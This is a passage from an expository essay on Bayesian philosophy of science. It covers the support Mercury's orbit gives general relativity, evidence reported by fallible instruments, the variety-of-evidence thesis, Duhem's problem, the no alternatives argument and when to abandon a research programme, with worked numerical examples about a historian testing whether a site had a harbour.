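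The figure also does not apply to Newton's theory without adjustment, which predicts zero, 20.8 standard deviations from Poor's value. For the unadjusted theory, the same method would give a ratio of about 10⁹⁴. This number is not realistic, because an unnoticed mistake in the measurements would be far more probable than a random error of that size. Howson's calculation uses the comparison with the unadjusted theory because he treats it as the only serious alternative at the time. How strongly Mercury's orbit supports general relativity therefore depends much more on which rival theories one includes than on when astronomers measured the orbit.

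Mercury's orbit supports general relativity because nothing in the theory could be adjusted to fit it. Howson writes that Einstein did not use the orbit to construct the theory, while Mortera and Thompson note that some scholars think he took it into account. By Howson's free-parameter argument, whether Einstein used the orbit matters only if he had other versions of the theory to choose from, as the historian had ten silting rates.

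### What the network keeps

In a Bayesian network, the probability table for a finding is separate from the record of whether anyone has observed it. In Mortera and Thompson's network for a murder case, the probability that the victim's blood was on the defendant's clothes is 85% before they enter any evidence. This is the average of the table's two entries, 90% if he was the killer and 80% if he was a witness. Setting the node to "observed" raises the probability to 100% but leaves both entries unchanged.

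Glymour's P(F) = 1 describes the node after someone has entered the observation. By then the network has used the finding to change the probability of the theory, so entering it again has no effect. To see how much an old finding contributes, one can clear the observation and compare the theory's probability before and after. Clearing the shells from the harbour network, for example, lowers the probability of a harbour from 67% to 10%, however long the historian has known about them.

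The software does this comparison easily, but it cannot check whether the probabilities in the tables are right. A historian who draws her network after finding the shells may give them a probability of 0.9 under the harbour theory partly because she knows they are there. If she would have said 0.5 before the dig, the likelihood ratio should be 10 instead of 18, and the probability of a harbour 53%. Clearing the observation would not reveal the mistake, because the 0.9 would stay in the table.

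## How much a prediction counts when reports can be wrong

Setting a node in the network to "observed" treats the finding as certain. But a historian who was not at the dig has only a report that the trench contained shells, and even an honest excavator can mistake crushed limestone for shell. Unlike the invented findings discussed earlier, such mistakes don't depend on what anyone hopes to find, but they can still greatly reduce how much a surprising prediction counts.

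### A network for a fallible instrument

Bovens and Hartmann represent the problem with four nodes. An arrow runs from the theory, T, to the finding, F, which they call a test consequence. Two arrows run to the report, one from F and the other from a node for whether the instrument is reliable. An instrument here can be a telescope, a laboratory or a witness. The network needs five numbers:

- h, the prior probability of the theory
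- p, the probability of the finding if the theory is true
- q, the probability of the finding if the theory is false
- r, the probability that the instrument is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report

A reliable instrument in this model always reports correctly. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the finding is real.

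If the theory is true, a positive report can come about in two ways. The instrument may be reliable and the finding real, which has probability pr, or the instrument may be unreliable and give a positive report anyway, which has probability a(1 − r). If the theory is false, q replaces p, but the other term stays the same. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore

(pr + a(1 − r)) / (qr + a(1 − r))

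The likelihood ratio for the report equals p/q, the ratio for the finding itself, if the instrument is certain to be reliable. If the instrument is certain to be unreliable, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the theory's probability.

In the harbour example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, so the shells have a ratio of 18. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the excavator can recognise shells, and that an excavator who can't would report them half the time, whether or not any are there. The ratio for the report is (0.81 + 0.05) / (0.045 + 0.05), or about 9. The report raises the probability of a harbour from 10% to 50%, whereas the shells themselves would raise it to 67%.

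### The ceiling on surprise

As with fabrication, the loss is much larger for more unexpected findings. The table keeps p at 0.9 and gives the likelihood ratio for different values of q, first for the finding and then for a report of it.

| q | Finding itself | Report (r = 0.9, a = 0.5) | Report (r = 0.99, a = 0.5) | Report (r = 0.9, a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
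| 0.05 | 18 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 17 | 150 | 138 |
| Almost 0 | no limit | 17 | 179 | 163 |

A prediction with a q of 0.001 is fifty times as risky as one with a q of 0.05. But if the excavator is 90% likely to be reliable, a report that the riskier prediction came true gives less than twice the support. However improbable the finding would be without a harbour, the ratio can't exceed

1 + pr / (a(1 − r))

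which is 17.2 in this case.

For example, suppose 10,000 sites were never harbours. If q is 0.05, reliable excavators correctly report the finding at 450 of them, and unreliable ones wrongly report it at 500. If q is 0.001, the correct reports drop to 9, but the wrong ones stay at 500.

The report is a collider, so a real finding and an unreliable instrument are competing explanations of it. A positive report makes us trust the instrument less if the finding was less probable beforehand than *a*, the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. For the historian, a report of shells raises the probability that the excavator is unreliable from 10% to 29%, and a report of the rarer finding raises it from 10% to 38%. A report of pottery, which most fields contain, lowers it to 8%.

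A very risky prediction is therefore worth testing only with a very good instrument. The report is roughly half as strong as the finding itself when a false report is about as likely as a real finding would be if the theory were false. To reach that level with q = 0.001 and a = 0.5, the excavator would have to be 99.8% likely to be reliable.

Exact predictions can avoid the ceiling because a faulty instrument is unlikely to give the predicted answer by accident. Suppose the historian predicts the year someone felled the timber for a quay, out of 1,000 possible years. If a faulty laboratory returns a year at random, a is 0.001 instead of 0.5. With q also at 0.001, the report has a ratio of about 810. This works only if the laboratory's mistakes don't favour the year she predicted, which is another reason not to tell the laboratory her prediction.

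### Repeating the measurement

In the earlier example, a second trench one metre from the first added nothing because the historian was already certain that the layer of shells was there. If she has only a report of the layer, a second report is useful. The combined likelihood ratio of the reports can approach that of the shells themselves but never exceed it.

Suppose again that each excavator is 90% likely to be reliable, and that a is 0.5. The table gives the ratio for one positive report and for two.

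| Reports | Shells (q = 0.05) | Rarer finding (q = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 17 |
| Two from the same excavator | 12 | 32 |
| Two from independent excavators | 17 | 239 |
| The finding itself | 18 | 900 |

An independent excavator helps far more because both excavators would have to be unreliable for their reports to mislead her. This agrees with what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence supports a theory more than similar evidence does, other things being equal.

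Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions. In one example, the theory has a prior of 50%, p is 0.9, q is 0.1, and a and r are both 0.2. One positive report raises the theory's probability to 65%. A second positive report raises it to 80% if it comes from the same instrument, but only to 77% if it comes from a separate one.

This is because two positive reports in a row from one instrument are good evidence that it works. Unreliable instruments in this example give a positive report only 20% of the time, so they give two in a row only 4% of the time. After two positive reports from one instrument, the probability that it is reliable rises from 20% to 76%. After one positive report from each of two instruments, the probability that at least one of them is reliable is only 67%.

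Two instruments are better if and only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

Here (1 − a)(1 − r) is the chance that an instrument is unreliable and would give a negative report. One instrument is better only when this chance exceeds 50%, so both a and r must be below 0.5. The exception therefore applies only to instruments that we distrusted from the start and expected to give a negative report if they were unreliable.

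Some Bayesians thought they had proved the variety-of-evidence thesis. They measured variety by how little one piece of evidence raises the probability of the next. In the example, a first positive report has a probability of 26%. After it, a second positive report has a probability of 51% if it comes from the same instrument and 30% if it comes from another. By this measure, the reports from one instrument are less varied, yet they support the theory more. Bovens and Hartmann point out that the supposed proof assumes the theory entails the evidence, which is seldom true of reports.

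### A second prediction

If the historian tests two different predictions with two independent instruments, a second positive report always raises the probability of the theory, but it can lower that probability if she uses the same instrument for both.

Suppose she uses a new underground scanner to study another site. There is a 50% chance that the site had a harbour and a 50% chance that the scanner works. She predicts a stone anchor and the keel of a boat. Each has a 30% chance of being there if there was a harbour and a 1% chance otherwise. Half the time, a faulty scanner reports whatever she is looking for.

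When the scanner reports an anchor, the probability of a harbour rises from 50% to 61%. When it also reports a keel, the probability falls to 58%, because the two reports together suggest that the scanner is faulty. A faulty scanner reports both objects 25% of the time, whereas even a harbour would leave both only 9% of the time. The probability that the scanner works falls from 50% to 24% after the first report and to 15% after the second. If a separate scanner had reported the keel instead, the probability of a harbour would have risen to 71%.

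In general, a second positive report from the same instrument raises the probability of the theory if and only if

pqr + a(1 − r)(p + q − a) > 0

It can therefore lower the probability only if a is greater than p + q. A faulty instrument must then give positive reports quite often, and the predicted findings must be fairly unlikely even if the theory is true.

### Reasons to trust the instrument

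So far, r has been just a number, but people usually trust an instrument because they have a theory of how it works. Bovens and Hartmann add a node for this auxiliary theory, with an arrow to the instrument's reliability. To keep the calculation simple, they assume the instrument is reliable exactly when the auxiliary theory is true, and the finding is real exactly when the main theory is true.

If the two theories are unrelated, evidence for the auxiliary theory always makes a positive report count for more. But the two may be parts of one larger theory. For example, the Standard Model of particle physics implied that the top quark exists, and physicists also used parts of the model to analyse the data in which they found it.

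Whether this overlap weakens the evidence depends on the prior of the main theory. Suppose the auxiliary theory has a probability of 80% if the main theory is true and 20% if it is false, and a is 0.5. The table compares this case with an unrelated auxiliary theory that is equally probable overall.

| Prior of the main theory | After a positive report, related auxiliary theory | After a positive report, unrelated auxiliary theory |
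|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 16% |
| 60% | 77% | 84% |

A connection between the theories makes the instrument more likely to work if the main theory is true and more likely to be faulty if it is false. This makes both correct and false positive reports more likely. With a prior of 10%, the connection raises the probability of a positive report from 63% to 90% if the main theory is true, but only from 37% to 40% if it is false. With a prior of 60%, the probability rises from 78% to 90% if the theory is true and from 22% to 40% if it is false.

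The connection helps when the prior of the main theory is below (1 − a)(1 − r), which is again the chance that the instrument is unreliable and would give a negative report. An expert can therefore do harm by vouching for an instrument. Suppose a theory has a prior of 50%, a is 0.4, and we are 45% sure of the instrument. A positive report would raise the theory to 75%. An expert then raises our trust in the instrument to 50% by citing a related auxiliary theory with the same 80% and 20% as before. The same report would now raise the theory only to 73%. (How to divide the blame between the two theories when a prediction fails is discussed later.)

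Scientists can also test the instrument directly, which they call calibration. If the excavator correctly identifies two samples known to be shells, the probability that the excavator is reliable rises from 90% to 97%, and the ratio for a report of the rarer finding rises from 17 to 61. One sample of shells and one of limestone would make a better test, because an excavator who calls everything a shell would identify both shell samples correctly.

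Calibration is less useful when the correct answers are uncertain. Bovens and Hartmann consider checking an instrument against another that is more likely to be reliable but could still be faulty. If both instruments report something very improbable, their agreement can make both look faulty and so reduce the support for the theory.

### Random errors and lasting bias

Bovens and Hartmann concede that their all-or-nothing model of reliability is somewhat implausible. For a single report, this hardly matters. An excavator with a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of guessing is equivalent to one who correctly reports 95% of real shell layers and wrongly reports shells in 5% of trenches without them. Both give ratios of 9 and 17 in the harbour example. The ceiling on surprise depends only on these two error rates, so it remains without the all-or-nothing assumption.

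How much repeated reports count depends heavily on why the instrument goes wrong. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty instruments in science seldom err at random. Suppose an economist calculates the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment in several countries, and wants to know whether the benefits cause unemployment. If a third factor is behind the correlation, that factor will still be there when the economist repeats the calculation. But in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a misleading source could give a different answer each time, so getting the same answer twice would be evidence that the source was sound.

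Claveau also discusses OPERA, an experiment whose measurements in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. The cause turned out to be defective equipment, so repeating the experiment with it would probably have given the same wrong answer. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam.

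Claveau therefore treats an unreliable instrument as having a fixed bias. With probability a, it always gives positive reports, and otherwise it always gives negative ones. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier extend this model to theories with more than one prediction. The table below applies both models to Bovens and Hartmann's example, in which the theory starts with a probability of 50%.

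| Positive reports | Unreliable instruments are random | Unreliable instruments have a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 65% | 65% |
| Two from one instrument, same finding | 80% | 65% |
| Two from separate instruments, same finding | 77% | 77% |
| Two from one instrument, different findings | 85% | 67% |
| Two from separate instruments, different findings | 78% | 78% |

If an instrument's bias is fixed, a second report of the same finding from it adds nothing, because it was certain to give the same result again. Claveau and Grenier prove that in this model two independent instruments are always better than one. Bovens and Hartmann's most striking exception therefore depends on the assumption that errors are random.

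However, a second positive report can lower a theory's probability, and this happens more easily when the instrument has a fixed bias than when its errors are random. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the instrument is 75% likely to be reliable, a and p are both 0.33, and q is 0.01. A first positive report raises the theory's probability from 50% to 79%, and a positive report from the same instrument on a different prediction lowers it to 67%. With random errors, the same two reports would have raised it to 80%.

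Checking the same finding again can also be better than testing another prediction, even with two independent instruments. Claveau and Grenier show that this can happen only if p + q is less than 1. It typically happens with findings that are rare even if the theory is true but would almost prove it if they were real. In another of their examples, p is 0.25, q is 0.01, r is 0.5 and a is 0.25. Two positive reports of one finding raise the theory's probability from 50% to 85%, while one positive report on each of two findings raises it only to 79%. If someone reports a stone inscribed with the name of the harbour, the historian should probably send another expert to examine it before she looks for anchors.

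Real instruments usually fall between these models. A biased study may still be more likely to report an effect when it exists, and a good study sometimes gets the wrong answer by chance. Osimani and Landes (2023) allow for both in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. They find that the variety-of-evidence thesis still has exceptions, but considerably fewer, and that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

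Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, give the example of medical studies that a sponsor may have influenced. The choice between repeating the same study and running an independent one depends only on the likelihood ratios of sponsored and unsponsored studies, not on how strongly we suspect a sponsor's influence. Suppose an unsponsored study reports a real effect 80% of the time and a non-existent one 5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 16. A sponsored study always reports a real effect. Two positive results from the same source are then stronger evidence than two from independent sources only if the sponsored study reports a non-existent effect less than 6.25% of the time, which puts its ratio above 16. But people worry about sponsors because they expect a much higher rate of false positives. If that rate is 50% and there is an even chance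 of sponsorship, two positive results have a combined ratio of 6.5 from the same source and 10.7 from independent sources.

A perfect record can also look suspicious in this model, because even if the drug works, ten unsponsored studies would all find the effect only 11% of the time, whereas ten sponsored ones always would. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, an unbroken run of positive reports makes the instrument look increasingly reliable. Ten positive reports from one excavator would raise the ratio for the historian's rarer finding from 17 to about 810, close to the 900 for the finding itself. With a fixed bias, the ratio would stay at 17.

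Most sources, like OPERA and ICARUS, are only partly independent. Claveau found that making two sources slightly more independent can reduce their support for a theory, but only if each has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. When Claveau and Grenier added separate predictions to the model, they found exceptions even for reliable sources. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways. Claveau and Grenier use the same measure, so the objection also applies to their results for partly independent sources, but not to the comparisons in the table above.

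Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. It is a good one when the historian is choosing an excavator, since a second, independent person can catch mistakes that the first would repeat. It is less dependable when she is choosing what to look for next.

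## How one finding affects the parts of a larger theory

The historian's theory has so far been a single claim, but most predictions depend on several. Suppose she is now 90% sure that there was a harbour, and predicts that a trench along the eastern edge of the field will cut through the timbers of a quay. The prediction also depends on the old shoreline having run along that edge, which she is only 60% sure of. If the trench is empty, she has to decide which claim to doubt.

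The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists are always in this position. An experiment tests a group of claims at once, and a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem.

### Dividing the blame

In a network, the core theory T ("there was a harbour") and the auxiliary claim A ("the shoreline ran along this edge") each have an arrow to F ("the trench contains timbers"), so F is a collider. Suppose F has a probability of 0.95 if both claims are true. Otherwise its probability is 0.2, because farmers also buried timber to drain wet ground. T and A are independent before the dig.

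| | Before the dig | Timbers found | No timbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 54% | 85% | 7% |
| Only T true | 36% | 12% | 73% |
| Only A true | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| Neither true | 4% | 1% | 8% |

Adding the first two rows gives the probability of the harbour. It rises from 90% to 97% if she finds timbers and falls to 80% if she doesn't. The probability of the shoreline claim rises from 60% to 87% if she finds them and falls to 19% if she doesn't.

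The empty trench lowers the probability of the shoreline claim more than that of the harbour claim because the historian was less sure of the shoreline to begin with. If there was a harbour, the chance of an empty trench was 35%, since she could easily have been wrong about the shoreline. If she was right about the shoreline, the chance was 12.5%, since there was very probably a harbour. Had she been 90% sure of both claims, the probability of each would have fallen to 58%.

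Further evidence can change which part of a theory probably caused a failed prediction. If an old map shows that the shoreline ran along the eastern edge, the probability of a harbour falls from 80% to 36%. If the map shows the shoreline elsewhere, that explains the empty trench, and the probability returns to 90%. Astronomers made a similar check when they searched for Vulcan, an unseen planet proposed to explain the error in Newton's account of Mercury's orbit. Each failed search made that explanation less likely.

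Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, credits Jon Dorling with a Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem in 1979, which Mayo mocked as "Dorling's Homework Problem". One weakness of such solutions is that their results depend heavily on the priors. For example, someone who was 60% sure of the harbour and 90% sure of the shoreline would put most of the blame on the harbour. The historian can use the calculation to divide the blame given her earlier opinions, but she still needs grounds for those opinions.

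### How a change travels

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described all our knowledge as a web that meets experience only at its edges, so that a conflict there forces adjustments further in. He gave no method for working out the adjustments. Grim, Seidl and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Theories as Bayesian Nets*, use Bayesian networks to do this. The nodes are the claims of a theory, and an arrow runs from a more general claim to one that scientists infer from it. (What arrows between claims should mean is discussed later.)

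Their simplest example is a chain of three claims, x → y → z. Claim x has a prior of 0.6. Claim y has a probability of 0.7 if x is true and 0.3 if it is false, which gives it a prior of 0.54. Claim z has a probability of 0.3 if y is true and 0.7 if it is false, which gives it a prior of 0.48. Some evidence then arrives that is three times as probable if y is false as if it is true. The change spreads in three steps:

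1. By Bayes' theorem, y falls from 0.54 to 0.28.
2. Going down the chain, the new probability of z is 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.72, or 0.59.
3. Going up the chain, x has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.54 = 0.78 if y is true and 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.46 = 0.39 if y is false. Its new probability is therefore 0.78 × 0.28 + 0.39 × 0.72, or 0.50.

The three probabilities change by a total of 0.46. Evidence of the same strength against x or z has a smaller total effect.

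| Evidence against | x | y | z | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 to 0.33 | 0.54 to 0.43 | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.42 |
| y | 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.54 to 0.28 | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0.46 |
| z | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.24 | 0.38 |

Each arrow in this chain passes on only about 40% of a change. Evidence about x therefore has little effect on z, which is two steps away, while y is only one step from both x and z.

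However, evidence about the middle of a theory does not always have the largest effect. Another of their networks has a core claim with a probability of 80%, two claims that depend on it, and two more that depend on each of those. Evidence nine times as probable if the core claim is false changes the seven probabilities by a total of 1.21, and equally strong evidence against one of the four claims at the bottom changes them by 0.60. But favourable evidence changes them by 0.42 if it concerns the core claim and by 0.62 if it concerns the bottom claim, because the probability of a claim that scientists already believe can fall much further than it can rise.

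Grim and colleagues also measure the effect using Brier divergence and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Brier divergence averages the squared changes in probability, so it gives extra weight to large ones. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the logarithms of the old and new probabilities. By both measures, unfavourable evidence affects the seven-claim network most when it bears on the core, and favourable evidence does so when it bears on the two claims in the middle.

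The effect of evidence also depends on how claims combine. Suppose a claim has two parents, each with a probability of 60%. If the claim is 90% probable when both parents are true and 10% probable otherwise, as in a stricter version of the quay prediction, unfavourable evidence about a parent has more effect than unfavourable evidence about the claim itself. The reverse holds if one true parent is enough to make the claim 90% probable.

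Grim and colleagues finish with a network of 24 claims about COVID-19. Evidence against germ theory changes the network about 13 times as much as equally strong evidence for it, measured by Brier divergence. Of all the claims, the claim that handwashing stops the spread of COVID-19 has the least effect on the network when the evidence is unfavourable and the most when it is favourable. This last result is less interesting than it looks, because the claim had plenty of room to rise from its prior of only about 39%, and Grim and colleagues call the network's probabilities largely ad hoc.

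They acknowledge other simplifications. Their networks leave out relevant claims and assume more independence than real theories have. When they compare networks of different shapes, they put the same probabilities on every arrow. They consider one piece of evidence at a time and never add or remove a claim. Their measures also count every claim equally, so splitting one claim into five smaller ones would make its parent look more important without changing the theory.

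The method is still useful for deciding what to test, as long as the investigator says which claims matter. A historian who cares only about the harbour should look at how much a result could change the probability of T and ignore its effect on the rest of the network.

### Sudden changes

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers work within an accepted theory, interrupted by revolutions that replace it. In a second paper, *The punctuated equilibrium of scientific change* (2022), Grim, Seidl and colleagues ask whether a network would show the same pattern as it receives a stream of evidence. At each step, their program picks a claim at random and supplies evidence for or against it. The strength of the evidence is also random, but never greater than 9 to 1. The program then updates the whole network.

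Over thousands of steps, long calm periods alternate with bursts of rapid change. The pattern also appears when most of the evidence concerns claims at the edge of the network, as Quine's image suggests it should. Grim and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of moving probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, suppose a claim has a probability of 99.9% and four independent pieces of evidence arrive, each nine times as probable if the claim is false. The first lowers the claim's probability only to about 99.1%, while the fourth lowers it from about 58% to 13%.

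| Pieces of evidence | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| One | 99.1% |
| Two | 92.5% |
| Three | 58% |
| Four | 13% |

Every piece of evidence in the table multiplies the theory's odds by the same factor, yet the first seems to make almost no difference and the fourth seems devastating. A sudden loss of confidence in a theory therefore does not show that the latest finding was especially important, or that scientists had been stubborn about the earlier ones.

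The simulation is a weaker model of scientific history. Its evidence is random and unrelated to whether the claims are true, so a claim's probability can approach 1 and later approach 0. In one run, the three claims in a chain had probabilities near 0, 0 and 1 after 500 steps, and near 1, 1 and 0 after 1,600. Real evidence tends to favour the truth, so a true theory should have fewer such reversals as evidence accumulates. Grim and colleagues say they have captured only some of what Kuhn described. In particular, a scientific revolution usually introduces new claims, and their networks cannot add claims.

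### Evidence for a general framework

Some parts of a theory are too general to predict anything definite. "The sea once reached this district" does not tell the historian what she will find in a particular village, but it makes harbours more likely there. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, represent such cases with a hierarchical model. A framework at the top gives a probability to each specific theory below it, and each specific theory gives a probability to the data. Usually, the framework has no direct arrow to the data, so its support comes entirely through the specific theories:

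P(data | framework) = the sum, over all its theories, of P(data | theory) × P(theory | framework)

This is the same average that made a slow-silting framework pay for its ten possible rates.

Suppose the historian thinks there is a 50% chance that the sea once reached the district. If it did, each village had a harbour with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If it did not, the probability was 0.05, because a village could still have had a port on a river. She visits eight villages and finds imported pottery in all of them. The pottery is weak evidence of a harbour, because the probability of finding it is 0.6 in a village that had one and 0.3 in a village that did not.

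The eight finds together raise the probability that the sea reached the district to 95%. The probability of a harbour rises from 27.5% to 64% in each of the eight villages, and to 48% in a ninth village, which she has not visited. She can be fairly sure that the sea reached the district but still unsure whether any particular village had a harbour, because all eight finds support the first claim and no village has more than one find of its own.

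Henderson and colleagues describe a computer experiment by Mansinghka and others with the same result. A program had to learn the causal links among 16 variables, some diseases and some symptoms. After 20 examples, it assigned a high probability to the general rule that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse, but could not yet identify which disease caused which symptom. With a few more examples, it used the rule to find the individual links almost perfectly. A program without the general level kept assigning probability to links that did not exist, such as a symptom causing a disease.

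Frameworks can also make new theories easier to discover. Suppose a medical framework allows behaviour to cause diseases and diseases to cause symptoms, but does not allow behaviour to cause symptoms directly. If researchers notice that factory workers often have chest pain, and no known disease explains the pattern, the framework leads them to propose an unknown one. Nobody had to list that disease beforehand, because the framework's rules already gave a small probability to networks with an extra disease.

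This partly answers the worry about rivals nobody has thought of. Someone still has to fix the highest level in advance, and the answer works only for theories that the framework could have generated. Henderson and colleagues accept this limit but point out that most new theories in everyday science are of this kind, and that even apparent revolutions often draw heavily on earlier frameworks.

Henderson and colleagues also use the distinction between frameworks and theories to answer an old objection about simplicity. Every line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the true curve is a line" can never be more probable than "the true curve is a quadratic". Yet scientists often prefer the line. Henderson and colleagues reply that scientists are comparing two ways of generating curves, only one of which can be right. Suppose the linear framework has a probability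 of 60% and the quadratic one 40%, and the quadratic one generates a line 10% of the time. Then the true curve is a line with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%, and a quadratic with probability 100% if lines count as quadratics, but the linear framework is still more probable than the quadratic one.

This is consistent, but it depends on treating the same line as the product of two different frameworks. That makes sense when the frameworks describe different mechanisms. If they are only different ways of writing equations, it is less clear what it means for one to be right.

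### When nobody can find a rival

Physicists cannot yet test string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, because its distinctive effects are far beyond the reach of present experiments. Some trust it anyway, partly because long searches have found no good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether a failed search for alternatives can support a theory.

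Here, T means that the theory fits all past and future observations, and S means that scientists have found no rival. The network connects T and S through a fork, in which a third node has an arrow to each. That node is the number of possible rivals that meet the same requirements and fit the existing data. There is no arrow between T and S because the theory does not predict that the search for rivals will fail. Another node, for the difficulty of the problem, also has an arrow to S.

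Dawid and colleagues prove that S raises the probability of T if:

- S tells us nothing more about T once we know the number of rivals.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
- Additional rivals never make a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- Additional rivals never make T more probable.
- We are unsure of the number of rivals, and some smaller number that we consider possible would make both T and a failed search more probable than some larger one.

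The proof allows for infinitely many rivals, as long as we are not certain that there are. To keep the number from being trivially infinite, Dawid and colleagues treat theories as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in the value of a parameter.

An invented example shows how much a failed search for rivals might raise the probability of T. Suppose T is equally likely to have no rivals or four, and is 90% likely to be true if it has none and 20% likely if it has four. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. When there are four rivals, scientists will fail to find any of them 10% of the time if the problem is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard.

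| What we know | Probability of T |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the search | 55% |
| The search failed | 68% |
| The search failed, and the problem was easy | 84% |
| The search failed, and the problem was hard | 59% |

The failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 62%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory. Since string theory is extremely hard to work on, the last row is probably the best guide to it.

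*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the argument, which does not need the number of rivals to be independent of the difficulty. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, challenges the assumption that T is more probable when it has fewer rivals. Scientists do not draw theories at random, so it is unclear why this should hold. In van Basshuysen's view, anyone who accepts this assumption has already accepted that a theory can gain support without being tested.

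Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample, with ten rival theories that each have a probability of 10%. Five of them imply some background claim, and the other five imply that it is false. If one of the first five is ruled out, Bayes' theorem raises each of the nine remaining theories to 11.1%, and the background claim falls from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen argues that this drop should then count against the four remaining theories that imply the claim, and calculates that each falls to 9.9%. But this counts the same information twice, because the 44% is already the sum of those four theories' updated probabilities.

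The general objection is stronger than the counterexample. A theory may have few rivals because the requirements for a good theory are mistaken. If the historian insists that any explanation of the shells must involve ships, she will find few rivals to the harbour theory, but their scarcity is no reason to believe it.

In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid defends the no alternatives argument by claiming that a successful research field can plausibly justify the priors needed for a significant effect. This seems the right place to look for support, because if theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests in a field, that is evidence that its requirements are sound and its searches thorough.

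### When to give up a research programme

If scientists search for a way to reconcile a theory with an awkward finding and fail, that failure can also count against the theory. Lakatos thought one should judge a whole research programme, or series of related theories, by how it deals with such findings. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary claims that they change when predictions fail.

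The network for the quay suggests when this policy is reasonable. After one failure, the historian was right to doubt the shoreline more than the harbour. But suppose she makes several predictions, each relying on a different auxiliary claim that she is 60% sure of. Each failure multiplies the odds of a harbour by 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44. The first three failures reduce its probability from 90% to 43%, even though each time she had more reason to doubt the auxiliary claim than the harbour. The harbour is then less probable than a new auxiliary claim, and two more failures reduce its probability to 13%.

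A success multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.2, or 3.25, which more than makes up for one failure. A programme can therefore remain credible despite many unexplained findings if its predictions also succeed fairly often. This fits Lakatos's view that every programme develops in an "ocean of anomalies" and that a good one keeps making successful new predictions.

Most of Hartmann's paper treats Bayesianism itself as a research programme. Hartmann says its hard core includes the principle that new information should change our beliefs as little as possible, but that Bayes' rule can be modified. For other programmes, Hartmann only sketches in words how a scientist might decide whether to continue. The scientist estimates how likely the programme is to contain an explanation of the awkward finding, and lowers that estimate after each failed attempt to find one.

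Suppose a scientist is 80% sure that such an explanation exists, and a year's work would have a 30% chance of finding it if it exists.

| Years without success | Probability that an explanation exists | Chance of finding it next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% |
| 3 | 58% | 17% |
| 6 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked Lakatos, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" No row in the table proves that the programme has failed, so the scientist cannot decide when to stop from probability alone. The decision also depends on how valuable the explanation would be and what else the scientist could do with the year. If another project of equal value had a 15% chance of success, the scientist should switch before the sixth year is over. A colleague with more confidence in the programme, or with no better project, could reasonably stay longer.

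## Choosing the nodes and arrows

A scientist who has no explanation for a failed prediction can always add one to the network as a new node. Suppose the historian gives her harbour a probability of 50% and predicts that a magnetic survey will pick up iron from the old quay. The survey finds nothing. If there was a harbour and nothing interfered with the survey, it had only a 5% chance of missing the iron. Without a harbour, a survey would find nothing 80% of the time and pick up iron from old farm tools the other 20%. The probability of a harbour therefore falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%.

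She then adds a node for interference, perhaps from an underground cable, with an arrow to the survey result. With interference, the survey would miss the quay 95% of the time. For simplicity, suppose interference doesn't affect the survey result if there was no harbour. The higher the prior probability she gives to interference, the less a failure to find the quay counts against her theory.

| Prior for interference | Harbour, after the survey finds nothing | Harbour, if the survey had found iron |
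|---|---|---|
| 0% (no such node) | 6% | 83% |
| 5% | 11% | 82% |
| 50% | 38% | 71% |
| 90% | 52% | 41% |

With a prior of 90% for interference, the failed prediction does not count against the theory. But as the last column shows, she would then also have had to believe that finding iron would lower the probability of a harbour, because the iron would more probably have come from farm tools. Nobody who ordered the survey to test the theory can have believed that, so she could explain away the failed prediction only with a prior that nobody would have given beforehand.

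The node may still be a good one, since cables do interfere with surveys and a prior of 5% might be about right. She can also look for separate evidence. Suppose an old map marks a cable under the field, and such a mark is 18 times as probable if there was interference as if there was none. Leaving the survey result aside, the map raises the probability of interference from 5% to 49%. The probability of the harbour is then 38%, and she is justified in using that figure because she has separate evidence of interference.

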